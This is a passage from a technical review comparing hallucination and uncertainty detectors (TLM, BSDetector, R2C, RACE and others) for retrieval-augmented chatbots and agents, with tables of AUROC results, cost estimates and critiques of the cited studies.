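Each study also cites the other in support of TLM. Cleanlab writes on its page that the later study found TLM had "universally higher precision/recall", but Sardana names a second detector alongside TLM on four of the six datasets. TLM may have been slightly ahead on those four, but "universally higher" suggests more than a slight lead.

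The two studies share a researcher, a language model and four datasets, so together they provide little more evidence than one study would. As of December 2026, no group without ties to Cleanlab appears to have published a test of TLM on RAG data. A company can still test its own product fairly, and anyone can rerun the second study because its code is public.

Even a faithful rerun would not show that combining different signals makes TLM work. TLM calls the language model several times, while the rating prompt calls it once, and repeating the same check can also improve a detector. Suppose a single rating has an AUROC of 0.75, and the shop averages five ratings of each answer. If the errors in the ratings follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an AUROC of 0.81 without a second kind of signal. Averaging also reduces ties, because it produces finer scores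 than the five that one rating allows.

An informative test would compare TLM with repeated ratings, agreement among samples alone, and token probabilities alone, using the same answers, language model and number of calls for every detector. Neither study includes this test. A plain judge had the highest F1 in the tests on TRIVIA+, but those tests don't answer the question either, because they did not include a detector that combines self-evaluation and consistency.

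### BSDetector in other hands

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) reports the most extensive independent test of BSDetector. It compares BSDetector with 15 other methods on five models that answered without writing out their reasoning or using retrieved documents. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. The paper does not report P(True) or sequence probability for DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers used through a commercial service.

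| Model | BSDetector | P(True) | Sequence probability | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | – | – | 0.57 |

BSDetector had the highest AUROC on Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3, but by less than 0.01. On Qwen3-4B, its AUROC was 0.10 lower than that of P(True), which needs only one extra call. On the Llama models, BSDetector was close to chance, while the eigenvalue score, which uses only agreement among samples, exceeded 0.80.

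The Llama results are consistent with the idea that adding a weak signal to a strong one can worsen detection, since P(True) was also close to chance on the same questions. Poor reasoning may be another cause. BSDetector checks the first answer against sampled answers that use step-by-step reasoning, and a model with 1 billion parameters may reason badly enough to contradict its own correct answers.

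Those step-by-step samples can be a large advantage with a stronger model. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, BSDetector reached 0.81 with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.69 for the next best method. Chen and Mueller saw a similar gain with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two Qwen3 models seldom solved these problems without step-by-step reasoning, and BSDetector did worse than chance with both models, at 0.35 and 0.37.

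When Qwen3-1.7B wrote out its reasoning before every answer, BSDetector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the mathematics problems, only 0.02 higher than SelfCheckGPT. On TriviaQA, BSDetector scored 0.65, compared with 0.85 for simply counting the distinct meanings among the samples.

Ou and colleagues tested three tasks with direct answers, as well as code generation. Across the five models and the three direct-answer tasks, BSDetector ranked answers best in 4 of 15 cases and did worse than chance in 6, though three of those six scores were close enough to 0.5, the chance level, that they could be luck. For the open models, the degree and eigenvalue scores had the best average across seven measures of ranking and calibration. Sequence probability came next, ahead of BSDetector and both forms of plain self-evaluation.

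BSDetector may work better on larger models. Within the Qwen3 and Llama families, using the larger model improved BSDetector's results by about 7% and those of P(True) and stated confidence by about 10%. Ou and colleagues think these methods depend on how well a model can assess itself. The largest open model they tried had only 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue.

The same experiment also shows that a method can have relatively low calibration error and still rank answers poorly. On Llama 3.2 1B, BSDetector had the lowest expected calibration error of the 16 methods on TriviaQA, at 0.16, but its AUROC was 0.45. Its average confidence was fairly close to the share of right answers, but it gave wrong answers slightly more confidence than right ones.

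### Self-evaluation against agreement among samples

A developer could drop one half of a combined detector if the other were reliably better. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared the two on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answering 150 questions. The design supplies context only where a dataset includes it, so this is not a RAG test.

The versions of HalluScan rank the methods differently. In the latest version, from May 2026, the results rank self-evaluation first and agreement among five samples second. Its abstract still ranks an NLI check first, with an AUROC of 0.88, but the results give it only 0.58.

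| | All answers together | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 57% | 93% | 74% | 2.5% |
| AUROC of self-evaluation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The first column is a poor basis for ranking the methods because the share of wrong answers differs so much between the three question sets. Rating answers only by question set, with TruthfulQA as the riskiest and ARC-Challenge as the safest, would give an AUROC of 0.91 on all the answers together, far above any of the detectors. The figures for the separate sets are more useful. Self-evaluation was slightly ahead on TruthfulQA, while agreement was ahead on Natural Questions. The 0.93 on ARC-Challenge depends on just five wrong answers.

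Averaging over combinations of model and question set, instead of pooling the answers, also reverses the order. Agreement then scores 0.69 and self-evaluation 0.63, but the difference is not statistically significant.

It is also unclear what Cherif measured as self-evaluation. The method section describes a model that rates each of its claims from 1 to 10, but in the results Cherif attributes the score's success to embedding similarity and says it takes five passes of the model. HalluScan is therefore weak evidence for preferring self-evaluation. It is better evidence for checking detectors on labelled answers before using them, because three of the six scores, including semantic entropy, were slightly riskier for right answers than for wrong ones on these small models, and Cherif had to reverse them. Cherif suggests combining self-evaluation with agreement but did not test the combination.

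### A second signal or a better judge?

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to RAG and uses a 2026 model as a judge. Qwen3-4B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, which pairs each question with a passage that does not always contain the answer. An answer counted as bad if the passage did not support it.

| Detector | AUROC | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
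| Qwen3-4B judging its own answers | 0.636 | None |
| Mean token entropy, the best single uncertainty score | 0.674 | None |
| Several uncertainty scores merged into one | 0.690 | Used to choose the scores |
| Classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal state | 0.784 | Used for training |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.846 | None |
| Qwen3-4B fine-tuned as judge | 0.870 | Used for training |

Merging uncertainty scores improved detection by 0.016 over the best single score. Replacing Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge improved it by 0.21. The merged score uses only uncertainty signals, so it doesn't show whether combining them with a judge's verdict would help.

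A rough calculation suggests that adding the merged uncertainty score to a good judge would improve detection only slightly. The calculation assumes that both scores are normally distributed, with AUROCs of 0.846 for the judge and 0.690 for the uncertainty score. The best weighting of the two reaches 0.87 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.85 if the correlation is 0.3. At a correlation of about 0.5, the uncertainty score adds nothing. Combining helps more when neither signal is strong, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in Chen and Mueller's tests.

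The judges ranked in the same order on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where other models had written the answers. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.76 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.89. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B to 0.94, but some of its lead may come from learning to recognize which model wrote an answer, or from learning the habits of RAGTruth's annotators. Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of this test because one model's probabilities are a poor measure of how certain another model was when it wrote the answer.

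One combination did clearly help. It checks whether the retrieved material contains what the question needs before the model answers, and whether the material supports the answer afterwards. Both checks were added to a program that retrieves facts from long conversation histories, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing the answers and GPT-5.4-mini doing the checking.

| Checks | Answers withheld | Accuracy of the rest |
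|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.4% |
| Before answering | 21.2% | 72.5% |
| After answering | 20.0% | 68.8% |
| Both | 35.9% | 79.3% |

Some of the last gain comes from withholding more answers, but the second check also found errors that the first had missed. About 57% of the extra answers that the system withheld when the second check was added were wrong, compared with 27.5% of the answers that had passed the first check.

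The two checks also overlapped very little. Assuming the pair withheld every answer that either check would have withheld alone, only about 5% of answers failed both, compared with 4% expected by chance. Combining checks works best when the overlap is this small. In the shop, the first check would catch a search that returned only the delivery page, and the second would catch a chatbot that had the returns page but misread it. There was still a lot of room for improvement, because withholding the same number of answers but choosing them perfectly would have raised accuracy to 97%.

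Uncertainty scores would be a poor substitute for the first check. On SQuAD 2.0, their AUROC for recognising questions that the passage could not answer was between 0.52 and 0.59. Qwen3-4B reached 0.92 without any training when asked whether the passage could answer the question, even though it was bad at judging its own answers.

### Gains and costs side by side

The next table compares combined detectors with the best single signal in each study. A dash means the comparison covered only ranking. The gains cannot be compared precisely across studies because, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) points out, differences between studies can come from the model, the questions, the way answers were generated or the available evidence rather than the detector.

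| Detector and study | Test | Gain in ranking | Gain in calibration | Extra language model calls | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector, Chen and Mueller | GPT-3.5 Turbo, four question sets, no documents | AUROC +0.09 to +0.19 | – | 7 | None |
| BSDetector, Ou and colleagues | Five models, TriviaQA, no documents | AUROC −0.36 to +0.01 | Best of 16 methods on one model of five | 7 | None |
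| TLM, Goh and colleagues and Sardana | GPT-4o-mini, six question sets, with documents | First or joint first, but not tested against its parts | – | Several; number unpublished | None |
| FRANQ, Fadeeva and colleagues | Four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, short answers, with documents | PRR +0.01 to +0.02 | – | Several samples | 200 per question set |
| Correction for retrieval, Soudani and colleagues | Llama2-chat and Mistral, with documents | AUROC −0.01 to +0.09 over semantic entropy | – | 11 | 300 per question set |
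| Drift with token probabilities, Ansari and Agrahari | Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, with documents | AUROC −0.01 on planted errors, +0.01 on RAGTruth | Calibration error 0.072 → 0.035 on planted errors | 0 | Needed to fit the weights |
| Merged uncertainty scores, Parchiev and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, with documents | AUROC +0.02 | – | 0 | Needed to choose the scores |

The two largest gains in ranking may not come mainly from combining detectors. Much of BSDetector's gain in Chen and Mueller's tests came from step-by-step samples. MiniCheck alone may explain the gain from Soudani and colleagues' correction, since they did not compare the two. Where researchers compared a combination with all of its main parts on questions with documents, the gain was at most about 0.02.

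Only Ansari and Agrahari's drift score clearly improved calibration, and its ranking of answers hardly changed. Better calibration would help a team that wants to withhold answers above a stated risk of error, but not one that only wants staff to review the riskiest answers first. A team with labelled answers can also calibrate a single score, such as a judge's rating, and should try that before combining several.

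None of these comparisons tested answers written by a leading model of 2026. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, served only as a judge. Newer models may assess themselves better, which would improve the self-evaluation part of a detector like BSDetector. They may also repeat their remaining errors more consistently, which would make the detector's consistency check less effective.

The number of calls is only a partial measure of how much computation a detector needs in RAG, because each call may have to process the retrieved passages again. Suppose the shop's prompt has 3,000 tokens, most of them passages, and a verdict with its explanation takes 100 tokens. The rating prompt then processes about 3,000 tokens and generates 100. BSDetector's seven calls process about 21,000 and, if each step-by-step sample takes 200 tokens, generate 1,200. Keeping the processed passages in memory between calls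 avoids most of the repeated processing, but BSDetector still has to generate twelve times as much text as the rating prompt.

For the same money, the shop could average several ratings or make one call to a judge that costs several times as much. On SQuAD 2.0, changing the judge improved detection far more than combining uncertainty scores did. A shop that already pays for a strong judge has less to gain from switching, since there may be no better model.

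Running the expensive detector on only some answers also saves money, but it can reduce accuracy. Cherif proposed using a cheap NLI check for the 40% of answers that look least risky and a five-pass method for the rest. This cuts the average number of passes from five to three but lowers the estimated AUROC from 0.69 to 0.63, about the same as using agreement among samples alone. The estimate averages the separate methods' scores and assumes that the program sorts answers by risk correctly, so a working system could do worse.

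FRANQ, the drift score, and Soudani and colleagues' correction also need labelled answers. A member of staff may be able to label two or three hundred in a few days, but the shop may need new labels whenever the system changes. BSDetector, TLM and an untrained judge can run without labels, but the shop would still need some to check whether they work, because BSDetector's results varied so much from one model to the next.

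## Do these scores still work when the model searches several times or reasons at length?

Most tests so far involve one search followed by one answer. In retrieval-augmented reasoning, the model writes a thought and a search query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. Scores based only on the final answer often do poorly on such systems, because much of the uncertainty comes from the earlier searches. Repeating the searches as well as the final answer gives better scores but takes more computation.

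### How an early mistake disappears from view

Suppose the shop sets its return periods by product category. To answer the question about opened headphones, the chatbot must search for their category and then for that category's limit. Headphones are in category B, which has a 14-day limit. But the first search returns a page about phone accessories, and the model assigns headphones to category A. It then searches for category A's limit, and the passages clearly give 30 days.

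If the shop keeps these passages in the prompt and samples the final answer ten times, it will probably get "30 days" every time and a semantic entropy of 0. The doubtful step was choosing the category, which the samples don't repeat.

Small risks also add up over a long run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a system with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, and 50 steps only 61% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because each one builds on the text before it, so accurate confidence scores for single steps do not combine into an accurate score for the whole run.

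### Changing the search to see if the answer survives

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, describe a method called R2C that disturbs the process on purpose. (Soudani and Hasibi also worked on the five rules for uncertainty after retrieval.) The system first answers the question normally and keeps the whole path of thoughts, queries and passages. R2C then creates ten new paths. For each one, it picks one of three changes at random:

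- **Paraphrase the query.** The thought stays the same, but the model rewords the search.
- **Reject the evidence.** The model writes a thought that dismisses the retrieved information as unhelpful or misleading, then a completely new query.
- **Validate the answer.** The model summarises the retrieved documents, checks whether they support the answer and whether it answers the question, and searches again if it finds a fault.

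Validation always comes at the end of the path, while the other two changes apply at a randomly chosen step. The system then continues normally until it reaches a new answer. Confidence in the original answer $r$ is the share of the $B$ new answers $r^b$ that mean the same thing, according to a language model:

$$C(x, r) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[\,r^b \equiv r\,]$$

If four of the ten new paths still lead to "30 days", the confidence is 0.4 and the risk score is 0.6.

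One of the paper's examples shows how this can expose an early error. The question was where the club that lost the 2003 South Australian football final to Central District has its home ground. The system wrongly identified the loser as Port Adelaide and answered "Thebarton Oval". Only one of the ten new paths gave the same answer, so the risk score was 0.9. But none of the ten found the right ground. Several kept the wrong club and disagreed only about where it plays. If Port Adelaide had always played at one ground, most of the paths might have agreed on a wrong answer.

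### How much R2C gains

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five systems that search repeatedly, all running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions, like HotpotQA's, require several facts. Each search returned three Wikipedia passages. The table gives AUROC for detecting incorrect answers, averaged over the 15 combinations of system and question set, and the average number of different documents retrieved for each score.

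| Score | AUROC | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.49 | – |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | – |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.68 | – |
| Agreement when only the last step is repeated, with the same documents | 0.71 | 6 |
| Agreement when the whole process is repeated | 0.74 | 15 |
| Agreement when the path is cut at a random step and continued | 0.77 | 16 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | – |
| R2C | 0.82 | 25 |

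Predictive entropy was no better than chance. This is probably because the model's last thought usually states the answer already, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

Measuring agreement with the documents held fixed worked much better for some systems than for others. On PopQA with ReAct, which alternates thoughts and actions, it had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.85 for R2C. But on MuSiQue with Self-Ask, which splits a question into follow-up questions, it had the highest AUROC of any method, at 0.81 against R2C's 0.76. That was the only one of the 15 combinations where R2C did not come first. Self-Ask answered only about 10% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so this AUROC depends on about 50 right answers.

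R2C also led with other models on three of the systems. Its average AUROC was 0.81 with Gemma2-9B and 0.83 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for cutting the path at random.

R2C combines self-evaluation, in its validation step, with agreement, which its final score measures. Other detectors keep these two signals separate. It is unclear whether combining them causes the gain. In a smaller test with two of the systems, one did best on PopQA with all three changes but slightly better on HotpotQA with paraphrasing alone. Self-Ask did best with validation alone.

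R2C reached an AUROC of about 0.77 with three new paths and about 700 generated tokens. The other agreement methods needed ten paths and about 1,700 tokens to reach a similar level. These token counts exclude searching and processing the retrieved passages, which may require more computation than generating the text. A system can generate the paths in parallel, as it can with ordinary samples.

R2C could help with the shop's outdated page if the new policy is also in the collection, because a reworded query might find it. If the collection holds only the old page, every path will lead to that page.

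### Adding the uncertainty of the search itself

R2C measures uncertainty about retrieval indirectly, through its effect on the answers. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, instead measure it directly and add it to the uncertainty of the answer. Their method applies to any tool that returns probabilities, such as a program that diagnoses a disease. For retrieval, they turn the similarity between the question and each of the five best-matching documents into a probability, and the system draws one document $z$ at random. The exact entropy of the final answer $y$ is

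$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid z, x) + H(z \mid x) - H(z \mid y, x)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about which document the system used, once the answer is known. It is hard to estimate, so they drop it and add the other two. They also make a version that uses semantic entropy for the answer.

Suppose the shop's five best pages match the question equally well. The entropy of the search is then ln 5, or 1.61. Even if all the sampled answers are "30 days", the combined score is 1.61 because no page stood out in the search. But the score would be the same if all five pages gave the right limit, even though subtracting the dropped term, also 1.61, would correctly bring the total to 0. The shop's outdated page causes the opposite problem, because it can match the question very clearly and produce a low score for a wrong answer.

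Adding the two entropies worked well with artificial tools. In one test, Llama-3-8B had to call a program that identifies types of iris. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the tool's entropy alone and 0.62 for the semantic entropy of the answer. However, the researchers built the tool to return a random answer half the time and to report equal probabilities when it did, which is a clearer sign of an unreliable result than any search engine gives.

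The gains almost vanished in the retrieval test, which used 150 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The collection included the passage with the answer for half of them.

| AUROC | Semantic entropy of the answer | Predictive entropy of the answer | Entropy of the search | Search plus semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
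| Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The combination beat the best single score by 0.01 to 0.02 on the Llama models but scored 0.04 lower on Mistral. With 150 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. The test also used only one search per question, and Lymperopoulos and Sarathy expect the approximation to get worse over several rounds as early errors accumulate.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answer

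Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and several traces can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four answers were New York, but their traces named different companies, including Ogilvy and Smith Barney. A score based on the answers alone would show fairly high agreement.

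Their detector, RACE, compares the main answer and its trace with five samples. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model first shortens each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds four numbers with equal weights:

- how strongly the sampled traces contradict the steps of the main trace, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer;
- how much the sampled answers differ in meaning;
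- how hard it is to predict the sampled answers from the main trace;
- the share of names and other entities in the original trace that the shortened one leaves out, as a sign of speculation.

In tests on seven reasoning models and four question sets, RACE beat the best of six existing scores in 27 of the 28 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.06 in AUROC. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81.

Shortening the traces was essential. Comparing the original traces by contradiction alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on HotpotQA, probably because long traces include many ideas that the model tries and abandons. With shortened traces, the same comparison reached 0.75 to 0.80 on the five models in a further test. For one of those models, it matched the full detector, so the other three parts added nothing.

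RACE increased the average time per question by 49%, from 31 to 46 seconds, on an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase came from generating samples, which answer-only methods that use samples also have to do.

Wang and colleagues do not describe a retrieval step, so their results cover reasoning from parametric knowledge. In a system that searches, two reasoning traces may differ only because the model found the same fact in different documents. RACE might then raise the risk score of a well-supported answer.

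### Using uncertainty to decide whether to search

A system can also use an uncertainty score before it settles on an answer, to help decide whether to search. In adaptive retrieval, the model searches only if it seems to lack the knowledge it needs. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 uncertainty scores with eight methods designed for adaptive retrieval, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets.

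With the uncertainty scores, the model first answers without documents. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, then uses the score to decide whether the model should search once and answer again. The purpose-built methods are more complicated. DRAGIN, for example, checks the model's uncertainty during generation and can search several times, using the model's attention weights to form each query.

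The table gives the share of answers that contain the reference answer, with the average number of model calls in brackets. The last column is for an oracle that always chooses correctly between no search and one search.

| Questions | Always search once | Maximum token entropy | DRAGIN | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.6% (1.0) | 50.6% (1.7) | 48.0% (4.5) | 60.8% |
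| SQuAD, without its passages | 31.2% (1.0) | 31.2% (2.0) | 29.8% (4.3) | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 61.0% (1.0) | 65.0% (1.2) | 66.6% (4.1) | 73.6% |
| HotpotQA | 41.0% (1.0) | 41.4% (2.0) | 43.0% (5.1) | 46.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 37.4% (1.0) | 37.6% (2.0) | 45.6% (5.8) | 50.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.0% (1.0) | 10.0% (2.0) | 13.4% (6.3) | 16.4% |

On the first three sets, where one fact is usually enough, maximum token entropy did about as well as DRAGIN with less than half the model calls. It was most useful on TriviaQA, where the model searched for only 22% of the questions and still did better than when it searched for all of them.

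Questions in the other three sets require several facts to answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores match the elaborate methods on these questions, but the 8-point gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA contradicts this. With the entropy score, the system searched for at least 95% of the questions in these sets, so the score had little effect, and the system could not search a second time. DRAGIN's advantage seems to come from searching more often, not from choosing better when to search. Its AUROC for predicting whether the model could answer without documents was only 0.46 to 0.58 across all six sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.71 for maximum token entropy.

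Adaptive retrieval saves searches but not model calls. A system that always searches makes one model call, while one that tests its uncertainty first makes up to two. The reported counts also appear to leave out the extra samples that scores such as the eigenvalue score require. Maximum token entropy needs no extra samples, so its counts are reliable.

A test on 1,659 real user questions from the company MTS AI gives a shop even less reason to skip searches. People rated the usefulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Searching every time scored 0.736, close to the 0.743 for choosing perfectly when to search. Using mean token entropy to decide cut searches to 42% of questions but lowered usefulness to 0.601.

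### What researchers have tested on agents

An agent takes actions over many turns, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or asking the customer a question. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether familiar scores predict whether an agent will complete its task. They used five models, including GPT-4o-mini and the newer Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tasks, three of which simulate customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company.

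The table averages the best AUROC that each kind of score achieved for each model and set of tasks. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results makes all the figures somewhat too high.

| Kind of score | Average AUROC | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | None |
| Self-evaluation of the whole run | 0.69 | One call |
| Agreement on the final message | 0.60 | Three more runs and NLI checks |
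| Agreement on the actions taken | 0.71 | Three more runs |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to another model | 0.69 | Three more runs and three calls |

Agreement on the final message was the weakest score, which fits the R2C results. Keeping the conversation fixed and resampling only the next action also worked poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks. Self-evaluation did nearly as well as agreement on actions and took far less computation.

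No kind of score was consistently reliable. P(True) reached 0.75 to 0.85 on the general tool-use tasks but only 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. The airline set is small, however, with only 50 tasks. Results for token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, sequence probability scored 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone.

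Stated confidence is also unreliable during a run. Lin and colleagues recorded it at several points in runs of up to 50 steps, with four models. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and some overconfidence appeared only late in the runs. Searching may contribute to this overconfidence. Bouchard and Chauhan cite research showing that tools that fetch evidence make agents overconfident, while tools that verify results can reduce the problem. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that search agents became better calibrated after training that rewards calibration, with little or no loss of accuracy.

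The evidence still has large gaps. R2C's tests cover only short answers, not the long reports that many search agents write, and Bouchard and Chauhan did not test agents that browse the web. They also scored each run only after it finished, which would be too late if the shop's agent had already sent a refund. Neither study tested BSDetector or TLM, so the results don't show whether those combined detectors would beat simpler ones on a chatbot that searches several times.
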